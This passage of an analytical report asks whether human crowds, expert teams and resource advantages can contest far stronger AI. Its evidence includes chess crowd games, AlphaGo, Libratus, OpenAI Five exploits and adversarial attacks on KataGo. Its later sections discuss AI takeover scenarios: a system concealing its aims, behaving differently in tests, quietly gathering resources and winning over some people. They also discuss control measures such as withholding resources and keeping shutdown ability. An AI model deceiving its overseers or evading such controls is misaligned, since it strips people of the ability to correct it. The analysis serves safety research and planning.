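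Kasparov could also see the crowd's plans. After the game he said he had read the public discussion, while the crowd could not see his analysis. In a footnote, Yudkowsky concedes that this weakens the evidence "substantially". It is hard to say how much reading the discussion helped him. At move 35 the bulletin board had hurriedly prepared answers to two possible king moves, and Kasparov played a third, which stunned everyone. The move was very strong, so he might well have found it without reading the discussion. Some later crowds used password-protected forums or had their opponent promise not to look. A group contesting an AI system would need similar protection if it planned on computers that the system could read.

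The result was also close. The crowd could have drawn until move 54, and Marko and Haworth note that even Kasparov failed to find the winning line when he analysed the game just afterwards. A conclusion about human civilisation shouldn't depend on one pawn move, and this one doesn't entirely. Even if the crowd had followed Bacrot and held the draw, it would have taken thousands of people to draw with one, which is poor scaling by Yudkowsky's count.

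A bigger problem for this report's question is that Kasparov was not far stronger than everyone in the crowd. The best grandmasters who contributed were rated perhaps 150 to 250 points below him. By the Elo formula, each would have had an expected score of 19 to 30 percent playing him alone. Krush was rated at least 300 points below him, for an expected score of 15 percent or less. Against Stockfish, the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.8 percent, and no human contributor would have much more than that.

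These objections weaken the synapse count more than they weaken the points about copying. Krush's tree saved a lot of work by letting people share results, but it depended on the time of one high-school student. Near the end she was travelling back from a tournament in Armenia, and a volunteer stayed up at odd hours to keep her informed. An AI system could have run another copy of its coordinator.

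### Anand's win and Carlsen's draw

In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, played about 70,000 people in a similar online game. He checkmated them after 29 days, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. Magnus Carlsen played more than 143,000 people on Chess.com from 4 April to 20 May 2025, and the game ended in a draw.

The crowd against Carlsen had 24 hours for each vote and five coaches: Benjamin Bok, Dina Belenkaya, David Martínez, David Pruess and Dane Mattson. Chess.com's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that its members posted more than 30,000 forum comments and cast 508,000 votes. This was about 16,000 votes a move over 32 moves, and the average participant voted only three or four times. The game was Chess960, or Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position, so ordinary opening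 books were nearly useless to both sides.

The crowd almost lost on move five. A natural-looking bishop move got 35 percent of the vote, only about 700 votes fewer than the move the crowd played. The bishop move would have let Carlsen win a piece for nothing, and losing a piece against him would very probably have decided the game. Carlsen called this "a critical moment" for the crowd.

After that the crowd became better organised. Mattson told TarjeiJS that members began to identify moves that might lose the game, anticipate Carlsen's options and agree on replies in advance. They also asked how he would win if they didn't collapse, and they traded pieces whenever they could. Carlsen had thought he was slightly better out of the opening, but he missed one of the crowd's ideas around move 15 and said the crowd never gave him a chance afterwards. The crowd then forced a draw by reaching the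 same position three times.

Computer help is a bigger worry here than it was in 1999, because by 2025 any voter could run a program far stronger than Carlsen at home. Neither TarjeiJS nor Popular Science mentions a rule about it for the Anand game or the Carlsen game, and a ban would have been hard to enforce on 143,000 people. The vote on move five suggests that a great many of them weren't using an engine at that stage, since any engine would have rejected the bishop move at once. But a few people passing off a program's moves as their own in the forum could have improved the crowd's play a lot. On move 12 the crowd played something that Carlsen was happy to see and only later recognised as good. People sometimes find such moves too, so this doesn't settle the matter. (For Karpov's game in 1996 computers matter less, whatever the rules were, because even Deep Blue, the strongest chess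 machine of the day, lost a match to Kasparov that year.)

The 2025 draw shows that a crowd with good advice doesn't have to lose to the best human player, and not losing can be enough for a group contesting an opponent. The draw does little to weaken Yudkowsky's claim about efficiency. If it took 143,000 people to draw against one, adding people still added little playing strength. But for a group with plenty of people to spare, efficiency matters less than whether it can avoid losing.

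Crowd size is also a poor explanation for the draw. If only a small core does the analysis, going from 70,000 to 143,000 participants shouldn't change much. Carlsen had already drawn with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and in 2014 he beat a crowd of fellow Norwegians. The crowd that drew with him as the world's top player must have differed from the one that couldn't beat him at 11 in something other than size, perhaps coaching, computer help or luck.

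### How many Elo points does a team gain?

None of these games measures how much stronger a team is than its best member. A draw would be an ordinary result if the crowd of 2025 was as strong as Carlsen, but a crowd 400 rating points weaker could still draw up to 18% of its games, so one draw is weak evidence of the crowd's strength. A hundred games would give an estimate of the difference in strength with a standard error of about 35 points, but playing them one after another, at 46 days each, would take more than twelve years.

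Small teams playing fast games would be much easier to test. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's paper, one reader suggested forming teams of two, three and four people with known ratings and having them play many games against individuals and one another. The games would give each team a rating to compare with its best member's. Another reader offered to start playing such games online, but nobody in the discussion reported any results.

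So for small consulting teams there are only guesses. One participant in that discussion thought that groups of up to about five might scale almost in proportion to their size, but that much larger groups would gain very little from each extra member, because people would spend more and more of their time getting heard and keeping up with everyone else. Elsewhere, a player of roughly master strength discussing the 1999 game bet that two grandmasters rated 2500 would be about even with Kasparov at one move a day, and that three would be favourites. Kasparov was then rated about 2850, so the bet implies that adding a second grandmaster is worth about 350 points.

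A gain of 350 points would be huge, and the estimate is only one person's hunch. Even if Carlsen and an equally strong partner gained that much by playing as a pair, they would still be about 500 points below Stockfish, with an expected score of around 5 percent.

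## Expert teams against stronger machines and the search for weaknesses

The internet crowds played champions who were only somewhat stronger than the crowds' best advisers. Teams of experts have played much stronger opponents in the form of game-playing programs. A team can try to beat such a program by finding better moves together than any member would find alone, or by looking for an exploitable weakness, a kind of situation that the program handles badly and that an opponent can bring about. The evidence on the first approach is a single exhibition game, which the experts lost. Searches for weaknesses have had mixed results, but one let an amateur consistently beat a program far stronger than any professional.

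### Five professionals against AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. On 26 May 2017, five world champions, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue, Tang Weixing and Zhou Ruiyang, played as a team against AlphaGo in Wuzhen, China. They consulted on every move. They had two and a half hours, followed by about a minute a move, and could try out variations on a study board, according to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017). The team resigned after 254 moves.

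The team that played AlphaGo had better conditions for consultation than any internet crowd has had, because every member was an expert, nobody could cast fraudulent votes, and AlphaGo had no access to the team's discussion.

The program was very strong, though. A few months earlier the same version had won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and that week it also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. If professionals had a 5 percent chance in each online game, they would lose 60 in a row less than 5 percent of the time, so their real chances were probably lower still. By the Elo formula, an expected score of 5 percent means a gap of about 500 points. (The online games were quick, which probably helped the program.)

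With that gap, a team would still lose about 70 percent of its games if consulting added 350 points, one chess player's guess for the value of a second grandmaster. Even a team as strong as AlphaGo would lose half the time. The defeat therefore fits almost any theory of teamwork, and we can't tell from it how many points consultation added. The team never got a rematch, because the next day Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that AlphaGo would play no more matches.

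The players may not have been trying as hard as they would in a title match. Hassabis and Fan (2017), in *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players*, had presented the game as a test of AlphaGo's "creativity and adaptability to their combined style". The American Go Association describes the team's approach as light-hearted and its play as "very balanced". Five people who have to agree may favor balanced moves, which may not be the best way to trouble a stronger opponent.

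Experts watching the game also misjudged one of AlphaGo's moves, as a commentator had misjudged its 37th move against Lee Sedol. After move 58, Ke Jie pointed out a move AlphaGo could make next, and the other professionals in the room teased him about it until AlphaGo played it.

### Average and worst-case strength

A rating measures *average strength*, or how often a system wins against the opponents it usually meets. *Worst-case strength* is how well it does against the opponent best equipped to beat it. The two can differ widely if a system plays badly in situations that rarely come up by chance, as David Wu said of Go programs.

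Suppose a program wins 99 percent of its games against strong humans but always loses in one odd kind of position, which arises by accident in one game out of ten thousand. The flaw lowers its rating by less than two points. But an opponent who can bring about that position in 97 percent of games will win at least 97 percent of them.

Training can leave such flaws in place. Many strong game programs learn by self-play, in which they play copies of themselves and adjust towards the moves that win. If neither copy steers towards the odd position, the program gets hardly any practice in it. Some idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs stop well short of that.

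Game theorists measure the shortfall as *exploitability*. Brown and Sandholm define it in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* as how much more a strategy would lose, on average, against a worst-case opponent than perfect play would. Nobody can compute this exactly for a game as large as Go, but Brown and Sandholm did so for some small versions of poker, measuring it in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand.

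One study compared two ways for a program to refine its strategy for the last round of betting. The first assumes that the opponent will keep to an expected strategy, while the second protects the program whatever the opponent does. In one small game, the first method cut exploitability from 91 to 6, while the protective method cut it only to 23. In another game, the first method raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while the protective method lowered it to 10. Programmers had known about protective methods for three years but had not used them because programs with these methods did worse in matches against other programs. People who choose between programs by their match results can therefore end up with the more exploitable one.

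### Four poker professionals against Libratus

Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, a program for a two-player form of poker called heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in that game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. Each played his own hands, unlike the Go team, which chose moves jointly. According to Communications of the ACM, their basic strategy was to find the program's weaknesses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* reports that they analysed the day's hands every night.

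One obvious place to look for weaknesses in Libratus was its handling of unusual bet sizes. The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to compute, so its precomputed strategy covered only a limited set of bet sizes. Early in a hand, the program usually treated an opponent's bet of any other size as a nearby one from the set. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but treating $150 as $100 can be costly. Brown and Sandholm spaced the sizes for the early rounds closely to keep these errors small. The professionals could look for remaining gaps by making unusual bets and seeing how the program responded.

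The probing also helped Libratus. Every night, a part of the program called the self-improver chose bets from the first betting round, based on how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from the menu. It calculated proper responses and added the finished ones by morning, so a gap the professionals found one day might be gone the next. "It's been taxing on us to try to find weaknesses," Chou said in a university video that GeekWire quotes.

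The four professionals found no strategy that won consistently, and they lost an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. Their losses totaled $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. A player who folded every hand would lose about 0.75 big blinds per hand. All four lost individually, and luck is a very unlikely explanation over 120,000 hands.

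Libratus's nightly repairs may not have decided the match. Nobody replayed it with the self-improver, which made those repairs, switched off, and Libratus could already beat the best earlier program by a wide margin without it. The prize money also gave the professionals little reason to help one another. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four, so a player who told the others about a weakness could reduce his own share. Paying a group for its joint result would give its members more reason to pool their discoveries.

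### The public against OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. In August 2017, a program by the AI company OpenAI beat several top professionals at a one-on-one version of the game. One of them, Sumail, lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the program and try to win however they could. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three kinds of exploit that these players found. In one, the player lured dozens of computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map while the program's tower slowly fell.

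OpenAI Five, the company's later program for the full team game, learned mostly by self-play over ten months. It played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 characters. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI did not know whether Five was as exploitable as the one-on-one program, so later that month it opened Five to the public for four days in an event called the Arena.

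*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4 percent of them, or 99.0 percent excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Only 29 teams beat Five, winning 42 games in total. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that it took 459 games for a human team to win one.

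One team won ten games in a row. Teams with at least one win won 24 percent of their games overall, and at that rate a run of ten would have a chance of less than one in a million. The team had clearly found something that worked repeatedly. ONE Esports describes its method:

- The players avoided group fights, where Five was strong, and spread out to attack along separate paths.
- They intercepted the soldiers that Five needed in order to break through their base's protection.
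- They used invisibility, which Five handled poorly, to attack buildings and escape.
- They bought items that damage buildings, so that once Five's main building was exposed they could destroy it before Five defended it properly.

Players discussed such ideas on Reddit and Discord during the event. OpenAI had also switched off Five's learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a method that worked once could work again against the same version.

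Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, because the 115 players who beat Five were mostly in the game's top rank, so exploiting its weaknesses evidently took a lot of skill. But the average team played only two or three games, and players had only four days to study Five. OpenAI later trained another version from scratch that won more than 98 percent of its games against Five. That was a large gain in average strength, but it doesn't show whether the team with ten wins could have beaten the new version in the same way.

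### A losing pattern in KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used a computer to do the searching. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the attacker, with the sole aim of beating it:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn during the attack. The attacker could ask what the copy would play in any position, but it had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's neural network.
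2. The attacker started with a random network and played against the frozen copy. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When planning ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary self-play program assumes that its opponent plays as it does.
4. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it started to win, the researchers gave it stronger versions and let them search more deeply.

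The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules that computers use. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple ban on early passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second attacker against KataGo with the ban in place, and this attacker found a much more serious weakness.

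A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. Human players easily see the danger, but KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

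This attacker won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

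Elo ratings can't represent these results because they rank players by a single number, and the results form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the pattern without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. KataGo still has the advantage in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received two stones and extra time when he played KataGo in 2026.

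Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. So in a great deal of play, humans had failed to find a weakness that an amateur could exploit once a computer had found it. People then used the same pattern to beat other leading programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The programs' errors were again correlated, so a committee of them would probably have misjudged the rings too.

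### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers began repairing the weakness in December 2022. They started a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions where a ring was already forming. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47 percent of its games with a slightly different version of the ring.

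In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, a neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's own network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise.

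| Program | Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | practice with newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| Research version of KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

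The rows involve different attackers with different amounts of training, so the rise from 47 to 65 percent doesn't mean KataGo got worse. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81 percent of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096. But no defence stopped every attack, and a human expert could carry out several of the new ones.

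Most of the successful attacks used rings again, with a different size, location or arrangement of stones inside. To a human, these are nearly the same trick, but KataGo learned to handle the examples it had practised on without learning the general idea. The new network's failure suggests that the cause is self-play or something else in how these programs learn, though a larger network of that kind might do better. One attacker also found a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

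These results cover versions up to May 2024. KataGo has continued to train since then, and methods of attack have also developed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a game-playing system fails and doesn't require training an attacker first. This makes the search faster, but people can use such a situation in a contest only if they can steer their opponent into it.

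### Opponents that learn or need to win only once

The people who found weaknesses in Five and KataGo could lose and try again. In the Arena, a team that failed lost only an evening. If each attempt has a chance *q* of revealing a weakness, people fail (1 − *q*)/*q* times on average before they succeed. With a chance of 0.2 percent, that is 499 failures. In a contest that an AI system needs to win only once, people get one attempt, so their chance of finding the weakness in time is *q*.

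They could avoid this by practising on a copy. A similar system may also work, since Pelrine learned the pattern from games against KataGo and then used it to beat Leela Zero. The computer attacker, however, won only 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero when used unchanged. A group with neither a copy nor a similar system would have to search for weaknesses during the real contest. Practice could also mislead a group if the system can detect a test and behaves differently in it.

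Developers who supervise their own system are in a much better position, because they can restart a copy after every failure. A weakness they find can be useful to know about even when they can't repair it. For example, a Go player who knows about the rings can still take KataGo's advice in most positions and disregard it when a ring appears.

Even a very good exploit may not be reliable enough if people have to win repeatedly. An attack that works 97 percent of the time has about a 54 percent chance of working 20 times in a row. At the 56 percent success rate against the May 2024 version of KataGo, the chance would be about one in 100,000. But if people need to win only once, for example to shut a system down, one weakness that they have kept secret could be enough.

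Secrecy matters more when the system learns. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. They suggest that a program could update itself while its opponents are still looking for an exploit. Such a program might still have weaknesses, as KataGo did after every repair, but people would have to use each one before it was repaired. People playing Libratus had until the next morning, whereas rings still worked against KataGo after 17 months of repairs.

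A more general AI system that understands explanations might fix a whole class of weaknesses after its first loss. People can explain the danger of rings to a beginner in a few sentences, but KataGo can't take advice in words and had to learn from very large numbers of games. The poker and Go results are evidence that great average strength doesn't by itself remove weaknesses, but they come from specialised programs of 2017 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about how long an exploit would last against a more general system.

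The searchers also needed computing power, but much less than was used to train their target. The attack on the 2022 version of KataGo used about 14 percent as much, and some attacks on later versions used 5 or 6 percent. A group could therefore search for weaknesses in a system that it lacks the computing power to train. But a capable AI system could run the same kind of search against people, using records of their past behavior, and people can't quickly retrain themselves to remove the weaknesses it finds.

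## Whether greater resources make up for weaker play

The crowds and teams described so far mostly started on equal terms with their opponents, but humanity would start with more resources than an AI system. People own the power stations, chip factories and data centers that AI depends on, and they write the laws. A system that consistently outthinks them might still lose, much as a grandmaster who starts with too few pieces can lose to a beginner.

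Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an AI system to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal replies that greater resources can make up for weaker play, since an amateur can beat a grandmaster by starting with an extra queen. Chess players call such a handicap *odds*, and it makes the argument measurable, because players can remove one piece and see how much the results change.

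### An amateur against Stockfish

Titotal, an amateur chess player, converted an online rating to about 1100 on FIDE's scale and took the chess engine Stockfish 14 to be rated 3549. The Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million against the engine. Titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it at the strongest setting on Lichess.

With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten against Stockfish. With two extra bishops, titotal won about half the time. With an extra rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. With an extra knight, titotal lost every game.

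At the start of a chess game, a queen is worth about 8 points, a rook 4 and a bishop 3.5, according to estimates in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a report from the project behind another top chess program. Two bishops are therefore much nearer in value to a queen than to a rook. The jump from 2 percent wins to 50 percent looks odd under the values beginners learn, which are 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and 3 for a bishop or knight, because they put two bishops only one point above a rook. But according to the report, those values apply to endgames.

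The extra rook also starts in a corner, where it does little until late in the game. Titotal therefore played the opening on practically equal terms, and by the time the rook came out, Stockfish had usually won back most of the advantage. In a contest that lasts a month, people would have the same trouble with a factory that needs a year to change what it makes.

A side with more resources and less skill does best in a contest with few options. Titotal's method against Stockfish was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points of material against 30. After both sides trade their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, so the human's lead has grown from 30 to 50 percent and Stockfish has fewer pieces to set traps with. Readers of the post pointed out that in noughts and crosses, even the cleverest opponent can't beat someone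 who knows the right replies.

### Programs that expect human mistakes

Titotal also posted the experiment on the forum LessWrong, as *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, and readers there objected that Stockfish is bad at playing with a handicap. It chooses the move that is best against perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it doesn't favor the moves a human would find hardest to answer. One reader complained that in lost endgames its king runs away to delay checkmate, which makes the win easier. Strong human players instead look for moves that are hard to answer. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave away his queen in every game of a series on Chess.com and still climbed to a rating of 2500.

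The developers of Leela Chess Zero have since built versions that try to induce human mistakes. Mcgowan, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, describes generating more than 400,000 practice games in which a network plays a piece down against another network that imitates humans.

The way a program looks ahead matters too. Ordinary search keeps shifting its attention towards the opponent's best replies as it finds them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a search that stops doing this after a set number of visits to each position where the opponent is to move. From then on it samples replies from the mix it had at that point, mistakes included, while it goes on improving its own side's moves. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

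| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra thinking eventually made the program worse at odds, because it found the refutations of its own best tricks.

The new programs have beaten some of the best players in the world while giving them odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores of David Navara and Awonder Liang. Those of Benjamin and Fabiano Caruana come from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, where Blass (2025) and others discussed the games. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives Nakamura's results, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives Jeffery Xiong's. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means that the human had three minutes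 for the game plus two seconds for each move.

| Human side | Handicap | Human's time | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–1.5 |
| Liang, December 2024 | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 2–8 |
| Caruana, January 2025 | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 0.5–8.5 |
| Nakamura | knight | fast | 2–14 |
| Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 4.5–9.5 |
| Xiong, 2026 | queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 20–14 |
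| Benjamin, January 2025 | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 4.5–3.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 9–22 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating (Liang's was 2687, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*). Between their matches, the developers replaced a general network with one trained for odds games. The program's share of the points at this time limit rose from 25 percent over six games to 80 percent over ten. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of over 400 points, though both samples are very small.

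Xiong was the only player to win the 2026 challenge, in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. Titled players, mostly international masters and grandmasters, had played more than 400 games at that time limit, and nobody else managed even an equal score.

Time is also a resource. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, scored half a point out of nine in fast games, while Benjamin, a much lower-rated grandmaster, narrowly won his slow match. Leela took only about a second per move in that match. An AI system in a real conflict would not have to wait for its opponent to move, as one LessWrong reader pointed out, so people could be short of time, as Caruana was.

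### How many rating points is a rook worth?

In Jerusalem the organisers offered prize money so that people would play seriously. The players who received rook odds had an average rating of 2166, and Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. That is 22 points to 9. Running the Elo formula backwards gives the rating difference that would produce such a score:

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{22}{9} \approx 155$$

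Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2166 + 155 = 2321, so a human with that rating should break even against it. With all its pieces, Leela would be rated about 3650, if Stockfish's rating is a fair estimate of Leela's. The rook therefore makes up for a rating gap of about 3650 − 2321, or roughly 1330 points.

With only 31 games, chance could easily move the result by 100 points either way. Counting only the titled players gives about 1230. The rating of 3650 is the least certain part of the estimate because it comes from a separate pool of computer players, and Leela was moving quickly on one home computer while playing up to twelve games at once. Its strength on equal terms may have been well below 3650, which would mean the rook was worth less.

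The same calculation for knight odds gives an advantage of about 1050 points, using Leela Chess Zero's estimate that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even in slow games. That is three times what one player guessed a team would gain from a second grandmaster. Carlsen, at his December 2026 rating of 2804, would be 204 points above the break-even level, so his expected score would rise from less than 1 percent on equal terms to about 76 percent. The advantage shrinks in fast games. With three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, a player given rook odds needs a rating of about 2900 to break even, about 600 points higher than in slow games.

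The value of an extra chess piece in rating points depends on how well the player can use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth around 1000 points when the weaker player is near international master level, about 600 when a player rated 1800 faces one rated 2400, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. An extra piece hardly matters to weak players because they lose pieces by accident so often.

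It matters even more whether the stronger side knows how to exploit people. Titotal, rated about 1100, won nine games in ten against Stockfish at queen odds. Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that a human needs a rating between 2300 and 2400 to break even against Leela at queen odds in five-minute games. The time limit may explain part of the difference, but a later reviewer on LessWrong was right to call titotal's main result "severely undermined". For people to have an even chance, an AI system that understands them well would need a far bigger handicap than Stockfish does.

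Kaufman runs the Leela programs on his home computers, so he isn't a neutral source, and results from casual online games probably overstate the programs' strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to harder odds, while people who keep losing play on. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. One reader there, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in a lifetime, beat Leela after about nine tries when it started without its bishops and knights. So titotal's general claim that even a near-beginner can beat a far stronger opponent with enough extra material still holds. In many strategy video games, however, the computer player gets extra resources at the higher difficulty levels and good human players still beat it reliably.

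### Would people keep their extra pieces?

A chess player keeps an extra rook until the opponent captures it, but people routinely give AI systems control of resources because this makes the systems more useful. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* predicts that when a system fails at a hard task, its developers will keep "giving it more tools". A company may legally own a machine that an AI system fully controls, but in a conflict the company has an advantage only if it can take back control in time.

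Each transfer also shifts the balance by twice the piece's value, since one side loses what the other gains. If one of the human's rooks changed sides at queen odds, the human's lead of 39 points to 30 would become a deficit of 34 to 35.

In titotal's hopeful scenario, people discover a hostile system early, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers. A human playing odds chess knows from the first move that a contest has begun, but people facing such a system might not. A reader of titotal's blog replied that a hostile system would not announce itself at its weakest, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. Another reader, on LessWrong, argued that a side with more intelligence and fewer resources should cooperate, make allies and quietly gather resources until it is no longer behind. A scenario in which the system attacks early assumes that it plays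 worse than a human would in its place.

This objection is strong, but it assumes that the system can hide its aims well from the moment it has them. Developers build systems in steps, and an earlier one that is worse at hiding its aims might reveal them. If none does, people lose time and don't know they are in a contest. The players who beat Leela in Jerusalem did it by simplifying into winning endgames, but people who are unaware of a contest have no reason to simplify anything and are more likely to connect the system to more of their affairs.

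Chess pieces can't change sides, but Titotal concedes that in the real world defections, betrayals, secret information and new technology all favour the more intelligent side. An AI system could also win over some people without persuading the rest, because humanity isn't a single player.

An AI system might not need to deceive anyone to overcome people's greater resources. If people held 100 units of some resource and the system held 1, and each year people traded a tenth of their remaining units for its services, the system would hold more than half of the total by the end of the seventh year. Every trade could be lawful and leave the buyer better off, and no single trade would stand out as the one to object to.

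Unlike chess players, people can change the rules. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader took Operation Bernhard, Germany's forgery of British banknotes during the Second World War, as a sign of how easily a clever enemy could bring down human institutions. Another replied that a government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's earlier balances, then issued notes that were harder to forge. That seems right for an attack that people notice and can still reverse, but it is less help if the AI system also keeps the records.

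### What withholding resources would cost

People could keep some resources out of an AI system's control, such as weapons, the power supply and the authority to change laws, and require a person's approval before it uses certain others.

How much useful work is lost by withholding resources from an AI system depends on how often the system needs them. Suppose it could take 1,000 useful actions a day and its supervisors have time to review 50. If every action needs approval, 95 percent of the work goes undone. If only one action in a hundred touches something people want to protect, they can review all ten and lose very little. People therefore lose little by withholding weapons and legal authority from a system that writes software or schedules deliveries. They lose much more by withholding money, software and access to other computers, because the system uses these all day. A company that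 withholds them may also lose business to a competitor that doesn't, so companies or countries would have to agree to withhold them together, and such agreements take time.

Withholding information can be an easier way to handicap a stronger system. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a list of handicaps that developers could impose on a system they don't trust. They could limit how long it can reason in ways they can't follow, tell it little about the safeguards against it, and give it no chance to practise against them. Leela had none of these disadvantages. It had practised for hundreds of thousands of games, and it could see the whole board.

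People can't withhold the computers that the system runs on, but they can keep the ability to turn it off. This ability is less useful when more services depend on the system. A town that uses an AI system only to schedule its buses can turn it off and put up with a week of poor bus service. If the same system also runs the hospital and the water supply, turning it off could do more harm than whatever people were trying to stop.

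## Whether people using AI tools can keep up with AI

A group supervising or contesting a far stronger AI system can also use AI tools, and good ones might bring its members much closer to the system's level than any of them could get alone.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the stronger claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. If they are right, no AI system will be far stronger than a human-machine team, meaning a person or group that uses AI tools but makes the final decisions.

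### The claim and two ways to test it

Narayanan and Kapoor think that focusing on intelligence distracts from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is the latest tool, so as it improves, the people who use it become more capable too. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that if AI never becomes much more capable than people using AI, controlling it is far more manageable than most writers on superintelligence suppose.

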